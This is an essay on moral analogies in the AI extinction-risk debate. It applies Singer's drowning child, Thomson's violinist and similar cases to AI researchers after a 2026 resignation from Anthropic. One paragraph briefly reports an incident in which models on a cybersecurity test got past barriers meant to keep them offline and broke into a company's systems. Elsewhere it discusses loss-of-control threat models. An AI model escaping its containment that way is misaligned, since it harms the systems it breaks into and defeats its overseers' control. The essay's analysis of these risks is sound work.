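# Moral Analogies in the AI Risk Debate: The Child in Danger, the Nuclear Race and Where They Break Down

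## Moral arguments from analogy and what they are used to show about AI

A moral analogy is an argument that a judgement people accept about one case also holds for another, because the two cases share the features that matter morally. Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the disputed case the target. In the debate about AI risk, the target is usually the conduct of AI researchers or their companies. The sources include a child in danger, a reckless driver, the physicists who built the atomic bomb and the nuclear arms race. Some people use these analogies to argue that researchers should quit or speak up, or that their companies should stop, while others use them to defend the companies' decision to carry on.

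An exchange in September 2026 set off a new round of moral analogies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models). He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well and raced anyway because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. He left two months before his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment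 break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, but without the same reach. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance, often called p(doom) in the field, above 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, which carried the post, rightly cautions that the figure is one person's estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. Still,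 the figure is not eccentric. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader who backed Coxon, wrote that researchers so far have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The fear is that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, might arrive before anyone has better methods, perhaps because AI systems will by then be building their own successors. If its aims differed from ours, we might be unable to stop it. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, connects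 the alarm with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models on a cybersecurity test got past the barriers meant to keep them offline and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected the technology to develop gradually and turn out safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

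Others reject the premise. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on large language models can become superintelligent on their own. (Such an agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out.) The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public, and that critics should dispute this framing rather than the percentages. Some of the security specialists Hall interviewed saw the July break-ins as security failures of a familiar kind. Many people took Hubinger's post for a public-relations blunder or calculated fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

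Newport still condemns the labs, without relying on the premise he rejects. He argues that, by their own account, the researchers are building something like a weapon of mass destruction, probably cannot keep it from going off by accident, and have no interest in stopping. Similarly, someone who points what he believes is a loaded gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger does wrong even if the chamber is empty. An analogy used to blame the researchers can therefore rest on what they believe, and a reader who puts the risk near zero can still accept it. But the danger must be real, or at least likely enough to act on, for an analogy to show that a government should close the labs.

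This exchange is full of comparisons. Newport likens giving hacking tools to AI agents to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog. The blogger Antonin (2026) compares Coxon to the Facebook whistleblower of five years earlier in *Good people refuse to do bad things*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* quotes a widely endorsed statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Coxon's word "gambling" is also a comparison. To tell whether any of these comparisons proves anything, we have to write out the argument behind it.

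### The form of the argument

Call the judgement J and the features that support it F. A moral analogy then runs as follows:

1. J holds of the source case.
2. J holds of the source case because that case has features F.
3. The target case has F as well.
4. Nothing in the target case defeats J.
5. So J holds of the target case.

Something defeats J if it cancels J even though F is present. For instance, a promise normally binds the person who made it, but not if someone forced them to make it at gunpoint.

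An example from Aristotle shows the general form of a moral argument from analogy. A speaker wants to persuade the Athenians that war with Thebes would be an evil. He reminds them that the Thebans' war against the Phocians was an evil because it was a war against neighbours, and that Thebes is a neighbour of Athens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) offers two readings of this argument. On one, the speaker generalises from a single case and then deduces the verdict on Thebes. On the other, he deduces it from an unstated premise, that war against neighbours is an evil, and mentions the Phocians only to make that premise believable. On both readings, the conclusion depends on the general claim about war against neighbours. Only someone who doubts that claim needs the Phocian example, and they will want to know whether a single war is enough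 to establish it.

A critic can challenge any of the four premises, but pointing out a difference between the cases is not enough by itself. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The best-known source case in this area is Peter Singer's child drowning in a shallow pond, and a comparison with that child does not fail merely because the AI case involves no water. A difference between source and target, or disanalogy, damages the argument only if J depends on it. The premise about defeaters is difficult to establish in practice because nobody can list in advance everything that might cancel a judgement, so even a good moral analogy remains open to new objections.

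Many comparisons in the AI debate are used to predict how AI will behave rather than to reach a moral conclusion. Newport's dog comparison is partly predictive. It suggests that an agent with hacking tools will do damage in ways nobody can foresee, as the dog would. Scientists often make predictions by analogy and test them by experiment. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that metal points attract the fluid, guessed that they would attract lightning too, and wrote: "Let the experiment be made." No experiment of that kind settles whether a researcher ought to resign. Newport's comparison also has a moral part, which is that whoever straps the trimmer on must answer for what the dog does. One can accept this and still doubt the prediction. But the two sorts of argument often depend on each other, since a moral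 analogy may count "this is likely to kill people" among the features F, and then somebody has to show by other means that the target has that feature.

### Thomson's violinist

The form is easiest to see in an example far from AI. In *A Defense of Abortion*, Thomson (1971) grants her opponents that a fetus is a person from conception and asks how they conclude from this that abortion is wrong. Their argument is presumably that every person has a right to life, that this right outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in and to her body, and that therefore nobody may kill the fetus.

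Thomson asks readers to imagine waking up in bed back to back with a famous violinist, who is unconscious. He has a fatal kidney ailment and you alone have the right blood type, so the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulatory system into yours. He will recover in nine months, but if you unplug yourself before then, he will die. Thomson expects readers to say that staying would be a great kindness but that you don't have to do it. She also expects them to find it outrageous if the hospital director replies that violinists are persons, that persons have a right to life, and that you must therefore stay in bed, even if that means for the rest of your life.

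In the terms above, J is the judgement that you may unplug yourself. The features F are that another person needs your body to live, that you never gave him a right to use it, and that keeping him alive would take a large sacrifice. A pregnancy due to rape has all these features. If nothing about the pregnancy defeats J, the woman may end it.

Thomson also draws a more modest and more secure conclusion. The violinist has a right to life like everyone else, so if that right always won, you would have to stay connected to him, but you do not have to. A right to life therefore does not by itself include a right to use someone else's body, and her opponents' argument has a gap. The violinist need not resemble a fetus closely to show this, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general principle. Applying the verdict from one case to another requires more, since the two cases must match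 in every respect on which the verdict depends.

Her critics concentrate on two disanalogies. The first is that the Society kidnapped you, while most pregnant women had sex voluntarily, knowing they might become pregnant. Perhaps they bear some responsibility for the fetus's being there, and perhaps this gives it a right to stay. Thomson answers that if you open a window to air a stuffy room and a burglar climbs in, you have not given him a right to the house. Nor would you have given one to a child that grew from a "people-seed" that drifted in like pollen through a defect in the fine mesh screens you had fitted to keep such seeds out. She concludes that the objection shows at most that some abortions are unjust killings, and she leaves open which. It has remained a serious objection, and Boonin (1997) devotes an article to defending her against it. The second disanalogy is that the violinist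 is a stranger, while the fetus is the woman's own child. Thomson replies that people have a special responsibility for another person only if they have assumed it, explicitly or implicitly, as parents do when they take a newborn home. She argues that a woman who took every reasonable precaution against pregnancy has not assumed this responsibility.

Thomson then supposes that the violinist needs only one hour of your time and that your health will not suffer. She thinks you ought to stay in this case and that it would be indecent to refuse, but she still denies that he has a right to the hour or that you would treat him unjustly by leaving. It would be odd, in her view, if people's rights faded as they became harder to honour. The wording of J therefore matters. "You may leave", "you ought to stay", "he has a right that you stay" and "someone may force you to stay" are four different judgements,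 and a source case that supports one of them may not support the others. In the AI debate, likewise, persuading us that Coxon did a fine thing in giving up his equity does not show that Hubinger does wrong by staying.

### Which similarities count

Two cases can have a lot in common without supporting an argument from one to the other. John Stuart Mill held roughly that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, but this rule accepts far too many arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments: each item matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. Swans of the same colour tend to be found in groups, but we can't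 infer anything from this about where to find congruent line segments.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a better way to keep track of an analogy, using a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The rows show the similarities and differences between the two cases, and each column shows how the features of one case are related. Known similarities make up the positive analogy and known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. John Maynard Keynes had introduced these terms in 1921. Here is Antonin's comparison in this form.

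| Feature | Facebook employee | Coxon | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee concludes that the company's product endangers people | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Insiders or internal papers support the employee | Yes, the company's own slides | Yes, Hubinger and Marks in public | Positive |
| The company kept the danger to itself | Yes | No, AI companies have at times stressed it themselves | Negative |
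| The product does the harm in question | Yes, to teenage girls' body image, by the company's own research | Unknown | Neutral |

Hesse was writing about science and required the relation down the column to be causal. In a moral argument, F is instead the reason that J is correct. She also held that an analogy fails if an essential feature of the source is among the known differences. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, no feature is essential in the abstract. Whether it is essential depends on what the analogy is for, as the row about secrecy shows. If the judgement is that the Facebook employee was right to expose what her company had hidden, secrecy is essential, and Coxon's case lacks it. If the judgement is instead that she was right to refuse any further part in something harmful, as Antonin's title suggests, secrecy is irrelevant and the comparison survives, though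 it then depends much more on the last row.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account starts from this point. He requires anyone who offers an analogy to state how, in the source case, the shared features are connected to the conclusion they want to carry over. They must also have reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, which means there is no critical disanalogy. His simplest example comes from geometry. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so perhaps among boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. One judges this guess by finding which assumptions the proof about rectangles uses and checking whether any are known to fail for boxes, rather than by counting the similarities between boxes and rectangles.

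In ethics and law, a stated principle takes the place of a proof. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in it. The court reasoned that a manufacturer owes reasonable care when a product could foreseeably do harm without it and the consumer has no chance to examine the product first. A later court applied this principle to engineers whose negligent repair caused a lift to fall. Another declined to apply it to a workman hurt by a faulty crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift resembles a crane far more than it resembles a bottle of ginger beer, but the lift case was decided like the ginger beer case. Without the principle, people comparing the three cases would probably have grouped the lift with the crane.

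### When a feature changes its weight

The usual way to test whether a feature belongs in a moral principle is to compare two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to ask whether killing is worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones sets out to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Most people think Jones is as bad as Smith, and Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

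It is harder than it looks to construct two cases that differ in only one respect. In a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Scott Hill points out that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith could not merely let him die, so the cases also differ in the options each man had.

The deeper problem, which Kagan (1988) discusses in *The additive fallacy*, is with the inference. Moving from "it makes no difference here" to "it makes no difference anywhere" assumes that each feature contributes a fixed amount to the moral status of an act and that the status is the sum of these amounts. But features may combine in other ways. Suppose two features, with strengths *a* and *b*, make a joint contribution of *a* × *b*. When *b* is 0, raising *a* from 1 to 2 changes nothing, but when *b* is 5, the same step raises the total from 5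 to 10. Someone who ran the experiment only where *b* is 0 would wrongly conclude that *a* is morally irrelevant. Kagan also argues that one can describe a different pair of cases, matched as carefully as Rachels's, in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. If a single pair settled the matter, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction.

Frances Kamm calls the positive version of the idea the Principle of Contextual Interaction: a property can behave differently in one context than in another. She is also less sure than most that Smith and Jones are morally equivalent. Suppose the boy could be brought back to life, but only by killing his cousin. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose, but not Jones. Not everyone will have a firm view about that, and Norcross (2008), discussing Kamm's book, criticised how much weight she places on judgements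 about cases. The criticism is fair, but the point about interaction does not depend on intuitions as delicate as these.

Thomson's own paper contains a plainer example. The cost of helping makes all the difference to what you owe the violinist: you should give him an hour, and you may refuse him nine years. With parents who have taken their baby home, cost does much less. They cannot withdraw support at the price of the child's life, she writes, because they now find it difficult to go on. The difficulty may be the same in both cases, but it counts for less once a person has taken on responsibility. This is awkward for anyone who wants to settle what AI researchers owe by looking at bystanders. A bystander can often plead that the rescue would have been too expensive. A researcher who is helping to build the dangerous thing seems closer to the parents, at least on the critics' description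 of the work, and a salary or a block of unvested shares may then be a weak excuse. (Whether quitting would help anyone is a separate question.)

### Three tests

These points give us three tests for any such comparison. We can practice them on Coxon's phrase about gambling with our lives. The source case is presumably someone who bets other people's money without asking them.

Bartha requires anyone arguing from analogy to state the principle behind it. A ban on exposing others to any risk of serious loss without their consent would be too strong, because everyone who drives to work exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death without asking them. The principle needs to limit the size of the risk or say what purposes can justify it, and people who agree that gambling with a friend's savings is wrong may disagree about the limit or the purposes. Hubinger's 10% would be far above almost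 any limit, but a critic who thinks the true figure is close to zero can accept the same principle and deny that it applies.

The next step is to vary one feature at a time and see whether the judgement changes. If the friend agrees to the bet beforehand, the wrong largely disappears, so consent matters. If the gambler hands over all the winnings, most people will probably still object, though less. If the chance of loss falls from one in ten to one in a billion, little objection remains. Kagan's warning applies to these results. A feature that changes the judgement matters in this setting, but one that makes no difference here may still matter in another. It is therefore worth repeating the experiment with a different background, especially when the target differs from the source in who created the danger.

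The remaining test is to look for an equally close case that supports the opposite conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a clearly superior rival analogy can defeat an argument from analogy. An equally good rival does not defeat the argument, but it shows that the argument has left something out. For example, a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who will die without the operation, even though the operation kills one patient in ten. The surgeon stakes a life without asking, and nearly everyone approves. A defender of the labs can say that humanity is in the patient's position, with diseases and other dangers that advanced AI might remove. The dispute then depends on two differences between the surgeon and the gambler, both open to argument. They are whether the people at risk face a comparable danger if nobody acts, and whether anyone could have asked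 them. Unlike the surgeon's patient, the public can answer, and part of Coxon's complaint, as The Next Web reports it, was that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

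## The child in danger as an argument about duty

The gambler and the surgeon act on other people without asking them, whereas Peter Singer's drowning child raises the question of what we owe to people we could simply leave alone. Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors of every kind had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the development costs of Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million. Singer argued that people in rich countries who gave little or nothing were doing wrong, and that it was a mistake to treat such giving as charity, which people may decline without blame.

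Singer argues that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without giving up "anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to prevent it. People in rich countries can do so by giving money, so they ought to give it. Philosophers call the second premise the strong version of Singer's principle. Singer thinks a moderate version is enough for his purposes, under which we ought to prevent something *very* bad when we can do so without giving up "anything morally significant".

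The two versions can imply different duties for an AI researcher. Suppose she would lose her work visa by resigning, and her family would lose their home. That loss is morally significant, so under the moderate version she has no duty to resign. Under the strong version she would still have to resign if doing so would save even one life, because a home isn't comparable to a life. Neither version implies that she may use whatever means would work, since Singer counts doing something "wrong in itself" as one of the sacrifices that can excuse us from the duty.

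Singer argues that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a child's death. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) describes telling his students that the rescue would also make them miss their first class, and they agreed unanimously that they would still have to save the child. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, the essay of that name helped to inspire the modern movement for effective giving.

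The verdict comes so easily partly because of what the case stipulates:

- The danger is certain. The child will drown if nobody helps.
- The victim is visible, and is one particular child.
- The remedy is cheap and sure to work.
- Only one person is in a position to help.
- Nobody else is in charge, such as a lifeguard or a parent.

Singer did not state all of these conditions. His original version doesn't mention other passers-by or a lifeguard, and readers tend to assume there are none. The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* (2026), a review of David Edmonds's book about the case, states this assumption: "There's no one else around". Singer claims that the duty would remain if we dropped several of the conditions.

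### Extending the verdict beyond the pond

He thought many readers would resist two consequences of his principle. It makes no difference how far away the victim is or how many other people could help.

Singer answers the objection about distance by arguing that nobody who believes in treating people impartially can discount a stranger for being far away. Distance once mattered in practice because we could not easily tell what distant people needed or get it to them, but relief organisations with observers on the spot have mostly removed that excuse. The objection has little force in the AI case anyway, because if superintelligence is as dangerous as Coxon thinks, the researchers and their own families are in danger too.

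The AI case has no victim that anyone can see. Peter Unger, in his 1996 book *Living High and Letting Die*, argued that this sort of difference affects our reactions far more than our duties. In one of his cases, you leave an injured trespasser by the roadside, knowing that he will lose a leg unless you drive him to hospital, because his blood would do more than $5,000 of damage to the leather seats of your vintage car. In another, you throw away a letter from UNICEF although you know that a cheque for $100 would save more than thirty children from an early death. Most people condemn the driver and hardly blame the person who bins the letter, even though sending the cheque would take less money and prevent more harm. Unger's explanation is that the injured man's need is conspicuous, while the children belong to such a large group of needy people that helping thirty of them feels futile, and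 he thinks neither fact matters morally.

A critic can answer that abandoning a bleeding man is more callous than throwing away a letter. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about the driver's character, and both people could still have had a duty to help. If Unger is right, the mild reaction many people have to a possible AI catastrophe is poor evidence of what they owe.

As for other possible rescuers, Singer imagines some more people standing around the pond. They have noticed the child and are doing nothing. He thinks it absurd that this would reduce your obligation. He then considers a more careful version of the objection. If everyone in my position gave £5, the relief fund would have enough, and I have no reason to give more than anyone else, so I need only give £5. Singer points out that this conclusion holds only if the others do give, and they won't. Someone at a frontier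 lab could make the same mistake by reasoning that if every researcher spent a fifth of the week on safety, the work would get done, so a fifth of the week is all that any of them owes. (There is a complication that the relief fund doesn't have. An extra pound feeds somebody whatever the other donors do, while a lone resignation may achieve nothing unless others follow.)

The objection from repeated demands is harder to answer. In a 2015 article, Travis Timmerman imagines a woman, Lisa, whose bank account hackers are draining at $200 every five minutes. She can stop them by walking into the bank, but on her way she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child, and every rescue takes five minutes. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life. Timmerman thinks Lisa is permitted, at least occasionally, to go into the bank while children are still drowning. He thinks we are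 so sure that we must save the child in a single pond because we assume it will happen only once.

Singer had already faced the charge that he asks too much. He agreed that, as the world is, his principle would have us working full time to relieve great suffering, but he could not see why this was a criticism of the principle rather than of our ordinary standards. He also suggested that what people feel able to give depends heavily on what those around them give and expect. Unger likewise accepts that well-off people must give away most of what they own. Readers who find this incredible can reject the principle and keep the verdict about the pond, because the pond case alone does not commit them to the principle. But the objection that the principle asks too much helps AI researchers less than donors, because a researcher has to resign from Anthropic only once. Members of the public are in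 Lisa's position, because campaigners can ask them for another letter, march or donation every week.

The *Study Guide* to Singer's essay on utilitarianism.net also lists "emergencies" among the standard objections. One version is that the duty of rescue applies to sudden accidents, while institutions should handle lasting problems. Singer discusses a related complaint, that overseas aid is the government's responsibility and private giving lets the government avoid it. He thought the opposite more plausible, because if nobody gives, a government will assume that its citizens don't care. Whether AI is more like an accident or a lasting problem depends largely on how soon the danger might arrive.

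### Rescuers and contributors

The simplest use of the endangered child in the AI debate applies Singer's verdict directly to the researchers:

1. Anyone who sees a child in mortal danger and can save it at small cost must do so.
2. Researchers at frontier labs see that superintelligence may kill everyone, children included.
3. They can reduce this danger by resigning, speaking out or refusing some of the work, and the cost to them is small beside it.
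4. So they must do one of these things.

To support the second premise, critics can cite Coxon, who wrote, according to TechSpot, that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity within this decade. The third premise, that something effective can be done, is open to dispute. Even if we grant both, the argument oddly likens researchers who are helping to create the danger by training more capable models to Singer's passer-by, who had nothing to do with the child being in the pond.

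In a closer case, a child is trapped at the bottom of a tank, and a worker's job is to run the pump that is filling it. If she has only a duty of rescue, she should do whatever gives the child the best chance. If a colleague would take over the pump as soon as she left, that might mean staying, pumping as slowly as she can get away with, and throwing the child a rope. If she also has a duty not to harm, she must first stop pumping. Most people would not accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse for drowning a child.

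Philosophers usually hold that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to rescue. Most people believe I may keep most of my savings even if the money could save strangers' lives, but I may not kill a stranger to protect my savings. Consequentialists such as Singer, who judge acts by their results, give this distinction little weight in itself. If the stricter duty applies to AI researchers, what they would lose by resigning excuses them much less than a similar loss would excuse a passer-by from attempting a rescue. The critics' case would then be stronger than the pond analogy suggests.

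The duty not to harm is also narrower than the duty of rescue, because it binds only those who contribute to the harm and requires only that they stop. Coxon could have met it by leaving quietly. If he also had a duty to warn the public, it must come from the duty of rescue or from something else, perhaps the fact that he knew things the public did not.

The change matters most for people who stay because they think they can make the technology safer. That reason, if it's true, is a good reply to the argument from rescue, since a rescuer should go wherever she can do the most good, but it is a much weaker reply to an accusation of doing harm. Its strength there depends on what a given researcher's work contributes. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and is close to the worker at the pump. Hubinger and Marks work on alignment and could say that they only throw ropes.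 Their critics will answer that a company can sell a model more easily once it behaves well, so alignment research helps pay for the next and more dangerous model. Both sides may be right, and the same work may reduce the danger in some ways and add to it in others.

The tank analogy overstates the certainty of harm, because the child is sure to drown if the pumping goes on, whereas Hubinger spoke only of a chance above 10%. The duty not to harm covers serious risks as well as harm that is sure to happen, but it does not forbid every risk, and we need a different source case to find the limit.

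### Parents who denounce

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller put the child to another use in an online discussion in 2025. He was addressing people who already fear AI, and he thought them too polite. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone threatens their children, parents denounce that person and rally others to punish them.
2. If the parents don't do this, onlookers conclude that there was no real threat.
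3. The people who lead, fund, staff and defend the companies building superintelligence are threatening everyone's children.
4. So those who believe this must denounce these people, and not merely warn about the technology, or nobody will take them seriously.

Miller also thinks these people deserve it, and he judges their character severely. But the argument above is mainly about credibility, and one could accept it without sharing that judgement.

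Someone in the same discussion replied that everybody agrees it is wrong to hurt children, while people disagree about whether AI is an existential threat. A parent who shouts that an engineer at OpenAI is attacking her child first has to persuade the crowd that an attack is happening, even though they already agree that such attacks are wrong. Miller denied that people are split. He pointed to the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which thousands of people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He thought most of the public were worried too, and only needed to find out that they were in the majority.

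More recent evidence gives Miller some support. Kalaycı (2026), in *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor*, a Turkish summary of a CNN report, mentions a poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence. But people can agree about the risk without agreeing about who is to blame. The heads of the labs signed the statement and went on building, so they evidently did not see it as an admission of guilt. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a public that mostly finds AI modestly useful, "a more clever Google search", while many of the people building it fear a catastrophe. A person can tell a pollster that AI might end the world and still be baffled to hear a neighbour who works on it called a danger to children.

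Others in the discussion argued about whether denunciation works, using campaigns against meat as their example. One participant said that if you call meat eaters murderers, onlookers have to decide whether the villain is the meat eater or you, and they will probably pick you as long as few people share your view. Another objected that nearly everyone eats meat, so the accusation falls on the audience, whereas hardly anyone builds superintelligence. That seems right, and it makes Miller's proposal less hopeless than the comparison suggests. Miller cited the movements against slavery and landmines, which made their targets shameful as well as illegal. His opponent answered that the harshest stigma came only after most people had changed their minds.

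The analogy fails where people disagree about AI, and this weakens Miller's claim about credibility, because a parent's denunciation persuades only people who already share her view of what is happening. The disagreement does not weaken the claim that the researchers deserve blame, since a man who really is poisoning a well is to blame even if the whole village thinks the water is fine.

Another problem with the first premise is that it describes what parents do, not what they are right to do. A mother who sincerely believes that vaccines kill children will denounce a doctor who offers one and try to rally other parents against him. Her anger is good evidence that she is sincere, but it is no evidence that vaccines kill children. Parental instinct therefore can't support the third premise, which needs its own evidence about AI.

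### What inaction shows about belief

Sceptics can turn the same idea against anyone who professes to be afraid:

1. A parent who believed that something was likely to kill their child would drop everything to stop it.
2. People who believed that AI might kill everyone would do the same.
3. AI researchers who say they believe this go to work as usual, often to build more AI.
4. So they don't really believe it.

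South First's *'AI could kill us all by the end of the decade'* (2026) quotes Coxon on what the builders believe, then asks, "So why are they still building it?" Taylor's *If AI Could End Humanity, Why Aren't We Acting Like It?* (2026) puts a similar question to society as a whole. Neither concludes that the fear is fake, though some sceptics come close. When PBS asked Newport what a company could gain from such a message, he said that it makes the technology seem more important, so people worry less about revenue, and that it helps recruit engineers in San Francisco, where this outlook is popular.

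The argument would be valid if the first two premises were true without exception, but Singer's readers are a large class of exceptions. Most of them believe their money could save dying children, yet few give much, and nobody infers that they secretly doubt famine exists. Singer expected this. He wrote that nearly everyone is at least a little selfish, so hardly anyone will do all that morality requires. His point was about duty, but it applies equally to belief, since people often fail to act on things they are quite sure of.

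AI researchers may also be much less sure of the danger than the parent at the pond. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks humanity will probably survive. This uncertainty explains some inaction, but less than one might think, because few parents would let a child sleep in a house with a 10% chance of collapsing. It better explains inaction by researchers who put the risk at 1% or less.

People who believe AI is dangerous may also fail to act because they see nothing useful to do. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon "fails to answer the most essential question" of what anyone is supposed to do about the danger. A father whose daughter is in surgery may sit in the waiting room reading a magazine, but that doesn't mean he thinks the operation is safe. However, a researcher at a lab can at least stop contributing, so this explanation fits the public better than lab staff.

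Others believe that they make things safer by staying, which is how Coxon himself explained the behaviour of his colleagues at Anthropic. Such a researcher is doing what a frightened parent would do, given her view of what helps. Hendrycks (2026) offers a more disturbing explanation in *Suicidal Compassion*. He says that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to bring about as much happiness as possible, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Such people, however many there are, could be sincere about the danger and carry on because they think the prize is worth it.

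Self-interest can also explain why a researcher who sincerely believes in the danger stays, even though they would die with everyone else. Suppose one resignation would reduce the chance of extinction by one in ten million. This barely improves the researcher's own odds of survival, and a large salary easily outweighs it. Across eight billion people, however, the same reduction would save 800 lives on average, and Singer's principle would require the resignation. So a researcher can believe in the danger, stay for the money and be doing something badly wrong. The sceptic mistakes this for disbelief. Taylor describes a similar pattern among companies and governments, each of which can justify its next step because a rival would otherwise get ahead. He compares it with climate change, where governments heard the warnings for decades and kept approving new projects.

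Inaction is still some evidence of disbelief, but how much depends on how many sincere believers would stay in their jobs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a worried researcher is sincere, and that all insincere researchers would stay. If nine in ten sincere believers would also stay, learning that this researcher has stayed lowers the chance of sincerity only to about 47%. If just one in ten would, it falls to about 9%. The sceptic needs something like the second assumption, but the first looks closer to the truth because there are so many ordinary reasons for staying.

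Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity. Coxon gave up shares that were about to vest, which is hard to explain if he was only pretending. Hubinger's post is more ambiguous. Axios notes that it appeared weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, which fits the suspicion that it was fear marketing. But the article also points out that influential figures such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton have voiced the same fear for years, so a publicity plan for this flotation can't be the whole explanation. Even if every researcher at every lab were insincere, this would not show that AI is safe, only that we had to find out about the danger without relying on what they say.

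### Parents in September 2026

For some people in this debate, the child in danger is their own. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who had founded an organisation on AI's effects on jobs. She saw the warnings on her phone while walking home from her children's school, a block from where she had hugged her four-year-old goodbye. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. Kalaycı describes Liz Black, a writer living outside Philadelphia, who thought for a long time about climate change before deciding to have a child. When her son was born three and a half years ago, she had not thought about superintelligent computers. Now she feels that a small group of people is holding everyone hostage.

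Kinder argues that parents must protect their children, that AI endangers hers, and that she must therefore do something about it. She isn't drawing an analogy with a drowning child, so no disanalogy can weaken her argument. It depends on whether AI really does endanger her children. Her duty is also stronger than that of Singer's passer-by, who owes the child only what anyone owes a stranger. On Thomson's view of parenthood, Kinder took on responsibility for her children when she brought them home, so the sacrifices needed to protect them are less of an excuse.

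These parents also let us check the premise about how frightened parents behave. Kinder cleared her schedule. Kalaycı reports that she has since proposed an organisation called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk, and that a mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington to ask her representatives to stop AI development. Others looked for support in online forums. Parents also have a specific measure to lobby for, since Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. All of this is ordinary political activity, and most of it leaves time for a job and looking after children. A few parents in a news report are hardly a representative sample, and reporters look for parents who have acted. Still, these cases suggest that believing in the danger does not make people drop everything, even when their own children are at risk.

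Parents also disagree about the danger. Kalaycı notes that many think the talk of extinction is exaggerated, and that some worry as much about what the technology is already doing to children. Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, warn against becoming "so consumed by what might go wrong" that we miss what is starting to go right. A parent who agrees with them has the same duty to her children as Kinder has to hers. If she expects AI to cure diseases that might otherwise kill her children, she may think that protecting them means letting the research continue.

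## Urgency and what one researcher can do

Singer's passer-by has only minutes to save the child. Critics who apply the case to AI tend to assume that researchers are in the same hurry, but a danger can be urgent in several ways that don't always go together. It helps to ask four questions:

- How soon will the harm come?
- How likely is it if nobody acts?
- When does the last chance to prevent it pass?
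- What could we learn by waiting?

The drowning child's case is urgent in every respect. Without help the child will almost certainly die within minutes, the last chance to help passes moments before that, and a passer-by who waits learns nothing useful. Because all three are true at once, we can't tell from this case which of them makes it wrong to wait.

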